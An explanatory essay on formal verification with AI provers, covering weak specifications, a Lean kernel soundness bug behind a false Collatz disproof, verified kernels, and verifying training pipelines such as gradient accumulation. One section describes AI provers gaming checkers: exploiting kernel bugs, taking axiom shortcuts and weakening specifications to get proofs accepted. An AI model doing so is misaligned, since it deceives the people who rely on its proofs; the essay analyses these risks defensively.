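Google DeepMind went beyond proving functions correct to proving security properties of a protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the 64-bit ARM machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. One of the proved properties is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

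The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody has to read. But they depend on about 26,000 lines that users have to trust, made up of the specifications and a description of the processor. That is three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel, and a mistake in those lines could undermine the result, just as Bentley's model of integers undermined the proof of binary search.

Much of this can be reused. Leip points out that a proof checker and a model of a processor are built once and shared by later projects, while each program needs its own statement of what it should do. The cost per program could therefore fall further as more teams verify software for the same processors, but this sharing will not reduce the cost of writing each program's statement.

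AI can draft the specifications as well. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, is among the projects that have delegated the most to AI. Language models wrote its specifications, its assembly code for six instruction sets, and the proofs that the code is correct and runs in constant time. Its developers, who have long maintained other cryptographic libraries, reviewed only the specifications by hand. Their job has changed from writing to reviewing, which is presumably quicker but depends on noticing errors in a specification that looks plausible.

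That is easier for cryptography, where published standards define what each algorithm should compute. In ordinary software, the intended behaviour may exist only in the maintainers' heads. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that read code and documentation, inferred properties that should hold, and tested them on generated inputs. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar. To prove that the function always returns a Sunday, someone would first have had to remove that intended behaviour.

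Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in saying so. But Sun and colleagues, who have no such interest, also describe writing the requirements as the last major task left to people.

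### Repairing proofs when the code changes

There is less evidence about maintenance, and some of it is encouraging. In Verified Garbage, language models optimise the assembly code and prove each new version against the same specification, which in effect means repairing the proof every time the code gets faster. In CryptoProver's early campaign, repairing the five proofs that had broken other modules took about 12 minutes and 4 dollars. Rechecking an existing proof can take very little time, as with the 34-second check of Go's extended GCD.

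All of these repairs kept the specification fixed. When a library gains a feature, the specification has to change, and a person has to review it again. A proof about a binary can also stop applying when a new version of the compiler produces different instructions from the same source code. Sun and colleagues call it "a pressing open question" whether generated proofs will remain maintainable as a library evolves. If an agent can write a new proof for a few hundred dollars, it may not matter much whether anyone can read and edit the old one, but nobody has yet reported replacing proofs this way for a large library over several years of ordinary development.

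### Finding bugs and showing that there are none

A team that only wants to find bugs may not need a proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules. The researchers tried to detect known past bugs and to discover new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. Logic bugs rarely cause the crashes that fuzzers detect, so a proof that a program never crashes would miss most of them too. To catch one with a proof, someone has to write down the rule the program breaks, which is usually unwritten.

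Simple searches also take people's time, because someone has to check the reports. Maaz and colleagues collected 984 reports from over 100 Python packages and reviewed 50 by hand. Of these, 56% were valid bugs and 32% were worth reporting to the maintainers. When a model ranked the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. Before filing any, the team still sent the most promising reports to three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug, and then the team checked them again. These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may well raise fewer false alarms.

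There is some evidence on the other side. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers on the Monad blockchain used Rocq to prove a property of the rules that decide how much money an account must keep in reserve. Within a few weeks they found a bug in the design, before anyone had begun to implement it. Tolmach and Klaus also mention that the head of Claude Code had a model formalize one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In both cases, as with TimSort, much of the benefit may have come from having to state the rules precisely. But these are individual success stories, and Anthropic's December study compared methods directly, so it deserves more weight on how to find logic bugs.

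Searching for bugs cannot show that none remain. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. In six months, a system based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, and only 25% of the bugs were the same. In separate experiments, the overlap was closer to 60%. By either figure, each tool missed many vulnerabilities that the other found. A team that ran only the fuzzer and fixed every bug it reported would still have shipped dozens of flaws that an attacker with a language model could find.

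A proof rules out every violation of the stated property within its model, including those that no existing tool would find. This matters more as AI makes the remaining bugs easier to find and exploit, which is Anthropic's main argument for verification. For an ordinary library with no written specification, a few simple searches for bugs are probably still a better use of a small budget. Proof is easiest to justify when the required property is short, even one missed bug would be serious, and the code changes slowly enough for people to keep reviewing the specification.

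## How can verified code still fail?

Verified code can still fail if the proved property is too weak, if the proof's model of the machine is wrong, if the bug is in code that nobody verified, or if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof. Most documented failures come from flawed specifications and unverified code. Lean's proof checker had a very good record until the summer of 2026, when people working with AI found several ways to make it accept false theorems.

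### Specifications that are too weak

Suppose the contract for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, with no element larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this contract, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Stronger requirements exclude more wrong answers. For the input 3, 1, 2:

| Requirement on the output | A wrong output that it still allows |
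|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, and every element occurs in the input | The empty list |
| In order, every element occurs in the input, and the length is the same | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, and a permutation of the input | None |

Similar gaps have survived in professional work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used CBMC to check aws-c-common, a C library that many of its other libraries depend on. AWS engineers wrote 169 proof harnesses and rechecked them as the code changed. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of moving those harnesses to other tools, which revealed no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications.

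One of these concerned byte buffers. A buffer records where its memory is, how many bytes it can hold and how many are in use. If it has no memory, its capacity should be zero. The specification instead required that zero bytes be in use, so a buffer with a recorded capacity of 100 bytes and no memory counted as valid. Other assumptions in the harnesses always gave the buffer some memory, which hid the mistake.

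Another harness tested a property only when a number `a` was both below `b − 5` and at least `b + 5`. No number is both, so the test never ran. AWS had looked for such problems using code coverage, which reports the lines a check reaches, but missed this one, possibly for several years. A different harness replaced the function that deletes an entry from a hash table with a simplified stand-in. The stand-in did not reduce the count of entries, which hid an error in another specification.

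The report on the byte buffers led AWS to review its existing proofs and fix many similar problems. As far as Priya and colleagues could tell, the library's code had been correct. But some of the proofs had guaranteed less than their writers intended, and the verifier's output didn't show this.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, looked for the same weakness in code and proofs by language models. They argue that a single "verified" percentage merges three questions:

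1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the program's contract refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

One example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its contract has no postcondition, the verifier may accept any function that terminates safely. If the contract refers to a specification that requires only that the result be zero or more, a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 still passes.

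To measure the gap between the first two questions, the team reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 small programming problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The 1.9% figure is slightly low because the team's check also rejects good postconditions that are self-contained, but this doesn't affect the 94.7% figure. The earlier system's instructions include an example with no postcondition, so the model was probably copying it rather than avoiding work. Only 77.4% of the programs passed the stricter of two sets of tests.

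Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any component whose contract does not refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (15%) on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although the team notes that faults in translation or in the test software could also explain some failures.

### Testing the specification

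A simple way to look for a weak specification is to break the code on purpose and try to verify it again. If a sorting function still passes after someone replaces its body with `return []`, its specification is too weak. This works best with automatic verifiers. In a proof assistant, almost any change to the code invalidates the old proof, however weak the specification is, so someone has to attempt a new proof of the broken version. AI provers that are inexpensive to run should make that practical, but the method still only covers the kinds of damage someone thought to try.

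Another test looks for preconditions that no input can meet. With such preconditions, every postcondition holds, even one that is always false. *KaPilot*, the system that writes contracts for Kani, therefore adds an always-false postcondition and runs the verifier again. If verification still succeeds, the original result was vacuous.

That would not have caught AWS's impossible condition, because the function still reaches its end when the branch inside it never runs. The tool that Priya and colleagues built instead checks whether each assertion is reachable. It produced many irrelevant warnings because compilers duplicate some code and delete code that can never run. Priya and colleagues say they do not know which bugs remain.

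Neither method helps with a postcondition like "the result is zero or more", which is reachable and constrains the program a little. Catching this kind of weakness requires testing the specification against wrong answers. Post2Exe, a check that Vempaty and colleagues borrowed from another benchmark, turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition should accept 7 and reject 0. The team ran a set of checks that includes Post2Exe on 1,316 of its programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, and only 535 passed.

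*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) applies a similar idea to Verus. It compiles Verus specifications, which do not normally run on concrete inputs, into executable Rust. It also warns that a language model judging a specification can miss subtle errors, which are often the ones that matter. Running the specification catches these errors more reliably, but only if someone has supplied a wrong answer that exposes them.

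### Assumptions and code outside the proof

CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq, has had bugs that could make it produce incorrect machine code without warning. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) identify places where such errors can enter, including the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, the tool that translates Rocq code into the language OCaml, and handwritten OCaml linked to the result. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes recalls that in 2011 a random testing tool called CSmith exposed bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

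The link between proved and unproved code is often an axiom. Monniaux and Boulmé give small examples of how this can go wrong. In one, a programmer wants to declare a natural number below 10, whose value the OCaml code will supply, but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the declaration is contradictory and Rocq can prove anything from it. The programmer can avoid this by first proving that at least one number fits the description.

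Another example links a function to OCaml code that adds one to a counter and returns it. Rocq treats functions as mathematical functions, which always give the same result for the same input. You can therefore prove in Rocq that two calls return the same number, even though they always return different numbers when the program runs. CompCert's developers avoid most such risks by trusting the outside code as little as possible. For instance, an OCaml routine decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers, but the developers don't assume that its answers are correct, and CompCert can check them.

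A more recent case is lean-zip, a library for the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. On its own, that theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left the data unchanged. Kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation, so that nothing would suggest the code was bug-free, and had a Claude agent attack it. After more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, but it had found two bugs in nearby code.

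One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code takes a size from the file's header and tries to reserve that much memory, so a 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime asks for n + 24 bytes. If n is close to 2<sup>64</sup>, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the program then reads far more data than the array can hold. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary search bug, but in the runtime that the verified code depends on.

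Larger projects show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where proved components met unproved ones. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The verifier proved 49,280 obligations, but verification still missed several critical defects.

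Verification tools are also software, so they can have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a solver that many verifiers use. The bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier. One remedy is to make solvers produce checkable proofs, as the SAT competition does.

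Teams usually check that a model matches the real code by random comparison. They prove properties of a simple model, write fast production code separately, and run both on millions of generated inputs. If the results differ, either the model or the code is wrong. The campaign to verify Rust's library found its faulty SIMD operations this way. The method takes little effort and tests the match between model and code, which a proof about the model only assumes. However, it covers only the inputs that the generator is likely to produce, and it compares only results, so it would miss drift like that in Go's extended GCD.

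### A false disproof in Lean

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof contained no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel.

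In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof is a term of that type. The kernel accepts a proof if the term really does have the right type. One type, `False`, has no terms, and anyone who could produce one could go on to prove any theorem at all. The bug made this possible:

1. Lean users can define types that contain themselves inside another type. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees.
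2. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which in this example is roughly a special version of "list" for trees.
3. Some types have a parameter that none of their fields uses. Such a parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the definition had put there.
4. By putting a term of the wrong type in that position, a user could obtain a proof of `False`.

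Ordinary Lean code cannot exploit this bug, because Lean's front end checks the same position and rejects the bad term. Someone has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel, so an honest user would be very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. But people who check proofs from untrusted sources were exposed. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the exploit also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

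Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but had a different bug, in how it checked access to a field of a data structure. Its developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, but Kumar's repository still used the older version. The proof put its bad term where Lean's kernel did not check, in a form that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

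Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. Over the next few weeks, they fixed many more problems. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several with an AI system for cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of these. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list others, including one false proof that nanoda also accepted. Another problem was a 32-bit counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and corrupt memory in a way that could lead to a proof of `False`.

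### Independent and verified kernels

Lawrence Paulson, a long-standing developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, draws on the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) to argue that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, but Paulson did not know of any case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

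That objection is weaker now, since nanoda rejects most of the false proofs that people built over the following weeks. But those people were already looking for bugs, and nobody has reported a case in ordinary use where a second kernel was the first to expose a false proof. A second kernel also helps only if its developers wrote it independently. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for such types was translated from the official kernel.

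A stronger remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to do this, which had already found one soundness bug. De Moura thinks the project would also have found the Collatz bug if the proof had reached that part of the kernel. In the summer of 2026, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So as long as set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of `False`.

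The con-leche kernel is both verified and fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, executing roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That matters only if the consistency proof depends on a kernel bug, which seems unlikely because the proof wasn't written to deceive. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is a more realistic worry. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. If the two versions ever disagree about a proof, the cause is probably a bug in a compiler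 or runtime.

Lean now includes both of these kernels, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs a proof through all of them. The main limit is size. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale to the largest developments, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

### Why AI provers strain these defences

Monniaux and Boulmé discuss Rocq's kernel, in which people had found about one critical bug a year. They were not very worried, since they could "probably assume" that CompCert's designers would not deliberately exploit such a bug. It also seemed highly unlikely that the designers would exploit one by accident in a way that escaped inspection and testing. This reasoning is reasonable for people who want a compiler that works.

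An AI system trained by rewarding accepted proofs earns the same reward for a real proof, a proof of a uselessly weak statement, and a proof that exploits a bug in the checker. It can also make far more attempts than a person. Suppose a million attempts at a difficult theorem produce one real proof and ten of the other two kinds, which I will call tricks. Training on these eleven accepted proofs will make tricks more common. The problem is worst when the program has a bug that violates the specification, which is what verification is supposed to catch. No real proof exists in that case, so every accepted proof is a trick and training rewards only tricks.

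The evidence for this varies by layer. AI provers have already taken shortcuts with axioms, as one did in CryptoProver's early campaign. An agent that also writes the specification can make its own job easier by requiring less of the code. Vempaty and colleagues found missing postconditions, but these do not show that any model weakened a specification on purpose.

The danger to kernels is so far mostly potential. Breitner has not seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. But agents clearly can, since an OpenAI agent turned one reported kernel bug into two different exploits, according to Lean's August notes. A developer who plans to train on accepted proofs should probably assume that exploits will eventually appear.

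People should keep the statement to be proved and the permitted axioms in files that the agent cannot change, and run the final check in a separate process. It also helps to keep some tests out of training, because a model rewarded for catching a particular set of deliberately introduced bugs may learn to write specifications that catch those and little else.

### Before trusting an AI-written proof

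Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, sets out tests for AI-generated proofs. The first test is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it exists.

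Sometimes the formal statement is about something else. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

The next test is whether the code compiles, which can be difficult for a large proof. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

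Even a successful build leaves room for deception. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny Lean files that all compile without complaint. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is prime. Different checks expose different tricks:

| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
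| Extra axioms or placeholders | 2 | Listing the axioms that the proof uses |
| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the proof through a kernel again |

A single command lists the axioms a proof relies on, and the list can reveal more than invented assumptions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug in how its runtime cuts up text. The bug was not in the kernel. The axiom list shows that this proof also relies on Lean's compiler, which a careful reader would not expect of an ordinary proof.

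Checking a proof with more kernels can't catch a misleading definition, because the proof is valid under that definition. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrates this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version requires only that subtracting the even number from the sum of the two primes give zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formal version for 20 and every larger even number. All six kernels in the test accepted the proof.

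Somebody therefore has to read the specification, and no program can fully take over the task. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into formal language requires, is harder than the halting problem. It also shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the written proof it accompanies. Such a mismatch matters less for software, because users need the right theorem about the program, however it is proved.

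Checking a specification by reading it works well when the specification is short, as it is for sorting, but badly when it rests on many definitions. The Xena post cites a Lean proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

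## Can training pipelines be verified?

So far, researchers have verified only parts of training pipelines. They have proved that some gradient code computes the right derivatives, and have built tools to prove that a plan for splitting a model across many GPUs computes the same function as the unsplit model. Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, although training hardware rounds nearly every result. Most of them also leave out the low-level code that does most of the arithmetic. Nobody appears to have proved a whole production pipeline correct, from its data to its saved model.

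Bugs in training software are easy to miss because a model often keeps improving even when a gradient is wrong. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test training software before a long run. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across 13 combinations of model and framework (the library that organises the training). Thirty-two of the problems were silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, kept falling.

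Plumbline runs tests rather than proofs. But to build it, Wen and colleagues had to write down what correct training means for each part of a run, and several of their definitions are nearly precise enough to prove. A pipeline has roughly six parts, and each has at least one property that someone could state formally:

| Part | Property | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Every conversation becomes exactly the tokens and labels that the model's official format prescribes | Correct formatting says nothing about whether the text is suitable |
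| Gradient computation | The computed gradient is the derivative of the stated loss | Exact only over real numbers |
| Compilers and GPU kernels | The compiled code computes what the source code describes | Changes of precision, and chips that nobody has modelled |
| Distributed communication | Many GPUs together compute what one large GPU would | Steps that can happen in many orders |
| Reinforcement learning with graders | Changing text that the grader must not read never changes the reward | Indirect routes from the text to the reward |
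| Checkpoint storage | Loading a checkpoint restores exactly the state that was saved | Someone has to list everything that belongs to the state |

### The average of the averages

A GPU often lacks the memory to process a whole batch of training examples at once. Training code therefore splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients up before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation. Language models usually train on the mean loss over all tokens (short pieces of text) in the batch.

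Until 2024, widely used training code computed that mean incorrectly. It took the mean loss of each micro-batch and then averaged those means, which gives the right result only if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Suppose one has 10 tokens and another has 90:

| Micro-batch | Tokens | Total loss | Mean loss | Weight the old code gives each token | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
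| Short | 10 | 20 | 2 | 1/20 | 1/100 |
| Long | 90 | 90 | 1 | 1/180 | 1/100 |

The average of the two means is 1.5, but the mean over all 100 tokens is 110/100, or 1.1. Averaging the means gives each token in the short micro-batch nine times the weight of a token in the long one.

Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning models, found the cause by removing the division and training on total losses instead. The loss curves for different ways of splitting the batch then matched, so the division had to be at fault. The fix is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide by that number.

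For every batch and every way of splitting it, the accumulated gradient should equal the gradient of the mean loss over the whole batch. Checking this property exposes the bug. Fireworks AI, which sells a training service, documents the same aim for its own code, that an update should not depend on how the batch was split. The proof is short over the real numbers. Let micro-batch i have m<sub>i</sub> tokens and total loss L<sub>i</sub>, and let M be the total number of tokens in all G micro-batches.

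1. The mean loss over the whole batch is (L<sub>1</sub> + … + L<sub>G</sub>) / M.
2. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of this mean is (∇L<sub>1</sub> + … + ∇L<sub>G</sub>) / M.
3. The corrected code computes exactly this, however the batch is split.

For the old code, step 3 would need ∇L<sub>i</sub> / (G·m<sub>i</sub>) to equal ∇L<sub>i</sub> / M. Unless the gradients happen to make the difference vanish, this requires every m<sub>i</sub> to equal M/G, so the micro-batches must all be the same size. As with TimSort, the step that cannot be proved shows where the mistake is.

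The property has to be about gradients, because comparing loss values can miss the bug. If both micro-batches above had a mean loss of 1, both formulas would give 1, but the old code would still weight the tokens incorrectly. The proof also holds only if the loss on one example does not depend on which others share its micro-batch. Batch normalization layers, for example, violate this condition because they rescale values using averages over the examples that the model processes together.

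### Why rounding gets in the way

On a real machine, even the corrected code does not satisfy the equivalence exactly, because splitting a batch differently changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Many models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent 256 and 258 but rounds 257 to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

A proof about the actual arithmetic would therefore need an error bound, and a test needs a tolerance, which is awkward to choose. With micro-batches of 49 and 51 tokens, the old code gets each token's weight wrong by only about 2%, and a generous tolerance could hide that error. A proof over the real numbers fails for 49 and 51 just as it does for 10 and 90.

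Wen and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the loss and the update at higher precision. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, their system also inserts that fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the inserted fault. Deliberately breaking verified code tests its specification in the same way.

A reasonable approach to the averaging bug would be to prove the formula correct over the real numbers and test the rounding separately. The proof rules out a wrong formula for every batch, including those where the error is tiny, and the tests only have to show that the code follows the formula closely.

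### What followed the repair

Problems continued after the formula was first fixed. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 of Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library reported that the loss became much larger with gradient accumulation switched on. The code was multiplying the loss by the number of micro-batches. Another user found that the development version no longer did so.

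The current version still depends on users to write custom loss functions correctly. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a custom loss function must take an extra argument for the total number of tokens to predict. Without it, the library divides the loss by the number of micro-batches, so a custom function that returns a mean would bring the old bug back. In contract terms, this requirement is a precondition on user-supplied functions, but the library states it only in its documentation.

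DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs, had a related bug until August 2026. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* explains that a loss could combine two passes through the model, one through DeepSpeed's wrapper and one directly through the model inside it. DeepSpeed divided the gradient by the number of micro-batches only for the pass through the wrapper, so with four micro-batches the direct pass counted four times as much as it should. Checking the equivalence property would have exposed this bug too, because the error disappears with only one micro-batch.

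Even 1.1 is right only if every token should count equally. Fireworks AI lets its customers divide by the number of sequences instead of the number of tokens, and some developers may want a short conversation to count as much as a long one. If each micro-batch contains exactly one conversation, averaging the micro-batch averages gives every conversation equal weight. The old code is wrong under either choice because its weighting changes with the size of the micro-batches, which users set to suit their GPU's memory.

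### Certigrad and TorchLean

The first system to prove gradient code correct was Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built in Lean. They illustrate their method with softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean works out the true derivative and leaves one claim to prove:

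1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The program should have computed the right-hand side. That equation holds only at x = 0, where both sides equal one half, so a test at that point would have passed.

Certigrad applies the method to whole models, including those that make random choices as they run. Its main theorem is that the gradients it computes are unbiased, meaning their average over the random choices equals the true gradient of the expected loss. Selsam and colleagues first proved this for a simple, slow program. They then wrote a faster one that reuses intermediate results, and set out to prove it equivalent to the first. Although the additional code was short, they found two errors in it while working on the proof.

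It also exposed gaps in the specification. The theorem is true only if every node in the model's graph has a unique name, the necessary derivatives and integrals exist, and a few similar conditions hold. To save work, Selsam and colleagues had deliberately started with axioms that omitted some of these conditions. Correcting the axioms added two preconditions to the specification but did not change the code. They considered it very unlikely that an honest developer would exploit such a gap by accident. The false axioms in CryptoProver's early campaign suggest that starting with incomplete axioms is riskier with AI provers.

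To test Certigrad's speed, Selsam and colleagues trained a small image model with it and with TensorFlow, Google's framework. The loss fell at the same rate, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer in Certigrad. But most of the running time went on multiplying matrices, which Certigrad did with Eigen, an unverified library. The running program also replaces the theorem's real numbers with floating-point ones, which the researchers acknowledge "technically invalidates the specification".

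The theorem would not have prevented the averaging bug either. Certigrad takes the loss as given, so a user who asked for the average of averages would have received a provably correct gradient of the wrong quantity. Someone would have had to state the equivalence between splits as a separate theorem.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes the approach much further. It lets people write models in Lean in a style similar to PyTorch, the most common framework for research, and represents each model as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication. Its central theorem is that if the derivative rule for each operation in a graph is correct, the gradient for the whole graph is too. To verify a new model, a developer therefore only has to check the derivative rules that nobody has proved yet.

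TorchLean also makes the dimensions of each array part of its type, so Lean rejects a program whose arrays do not fit together. This addresses a common silent bug. Suppose a model predicts 1, 2 and 3, and the correct values are also 1, 2 and 3, so the error should be zero. If the program stores the predictions as a column and the correct values as a row, PyTorch subtracts every correct value from every prediction, producing nine differences instead of three. The mean squared error is then 12/9, or about 1.33. TorchLean expands arrays this way only if the programmer explicitly asks for it.

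TorchLean gives rounding more attention than Certigrad does. The same model can run on exact numbers for proofs, on a precise description of 32-bit arithmetic, or on intervals that are certain to contain the true value, so a developer can state which kind of number a guarantee applies to. The proofs do not cover the GPU code. TorchLean includes theorems relating FlashAttention, a fast method for one of the main operations in a language model, to the ordinary definition of that operation. These theorems are about the method, and George and colleagues explicitly treat the CUDA programs that run on the GPU as external components.

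### Kernels, and a compiler that lost a token

A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, not an operating-system kernel like seL4. GPU kernels are hard to verify because they depend on the hardware and there are so many of them. Wen and colleagues point out that new kinds of layer can use different kernels depending on the training settings and the length of the text, so a layer may be correct under the recommended settings but wrong under others.

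They test one training step under each supported setting. The test compares the gradient g with a reference gradient g<sub>ref</sub>, which a separate implementation computes in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The relative error is

s = ‖g − g<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖g<sub>ref</sub>‖

and the test fails if s is more than four times the larger of two measured noise levels. One of these is the difference between two runs of the same code, and the other is the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. If the noise levels were 0.1% and 0.5%, the limit would be 2%, and a kernel with a consistent error of 1% would pass.

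Compilers can also introduce errors. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults that had made its Claude models' answers worse. One involved XLA, the compiler that prepares programs for Google's TPUs (chips designed for machine learning). A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The sampling code then discards the least likely tokens and picks one of the rest at random. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that this code sometimes discarded the most likely token.

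The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA was allowed to run some steps in 32-bit arithmetic, so steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could disagree. Suppose, for example, that the two best tokens have probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3015. In bfloat16, both round to about 0.3008. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits, it gets 0.3015. If the next step keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability reaches that maximum, it drops both.

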